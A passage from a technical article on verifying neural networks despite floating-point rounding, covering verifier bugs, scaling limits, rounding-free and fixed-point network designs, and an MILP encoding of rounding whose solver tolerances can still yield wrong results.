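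Ordinary bugs can also undo the benefit of modelling every bit. A faulty proof method unrelated to floating point caused the 2023 version of ESBMC to give 295 wrong answers on these problems, many of them false certificates. Its developers, who include Manino and his co-authors, found the fault only after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version made no errors. The 2025 version solved more problems but made ten errors, and the 2026 version again made none, though it solved only 114.

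Scale is the larger obstacle. On a set of 296 control problems, whose networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. A correct certificate of this kind is sound for the network as executed, but only for that C program, and only if the compiler preserves the order of operations and the mathematical library behaves as the verifier assumes. It does not cover the same weights running in PyTorch on a GPU.

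### Networks without rounding errors

The last approach changes the network so that the verifier and the machine cannot disagree. Jia and Rinard suggest requiring every neuron's output to be a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the machine's error is below E and

s₀s₁ > 2E,

rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact result.

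With both steps equal to 1/16, the sums are multiples of 1/256, so the method tolerates errors of just under 0.002. The earlier bound for a neuron with 784 inputs, about 0.0005, is well within that limit. The method works with any order of addition and any convolution algorithm, as long as the error is proven to be below E. However, the network must use coarse values from the start, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

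Fixed-point networks use only integers. In a format with four fractional bits, the integer 24 stands for 24/16, or 1.5. Integer addition is exact in any order unless a sum overflows. After each multiplication the network discards the extra fractional bits, but that rounding is part of its definition, so a verifier can model it exactly.

A verifier for a fixed-point network has to model the rounding, because a certificate for the original network may not carry over. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, gives a small network whose output is always at least 2.09375 in floating point. The fixed-point version rounds that value down from 33.5 sixteenths to 33 sixteenths, so its output can be as low as 2.0625.

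Mistry and colleagues express rounding down as two linear constraints. To round a value v, they introduce a whole-number variable z and require

v − d ≤ z ≤ v,

where d is slightly less than 1. If v = 13.75 and d = 0.75, then z must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13. The number d has to be large enough to leave one whole number in the range, but below 1 so that it never leaves two.

With this encoding, Gurobi running on eight threads solved all 315 of the MNIST problems tested. A solver that works directly on bits solved none of them within its time and memory limits. The bit-level solver did better than Gurobi on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where it timed out on 5 of 180 problems and Gurobi timed out on 20.

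The encoding is exact for the fixed-point network, but Gurobi still calculates in binary64. For 8-bit numbers, the recommended d is 1 − 2^−16. When v is a whole number, the next lower whole number then violates the constraint by about 1.5 × 10^−5, which is more than Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance. For the 16-bit formats that Mistry and colleagues also tried, the violation is only 2.3 × 10^−10, which is below the tolerance. Gurobi could therefore accept the wrong whole number, which might produce a false counterexample.

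The solver could also return "infeasible" by mistake, as in the 2021 attack. Verifying a network free of rounding errors therefore still requires a safe solver, or one that works on the bits themselves. The network must also run on a processor that rounds and limits its integers exactly as the encoding specifies.
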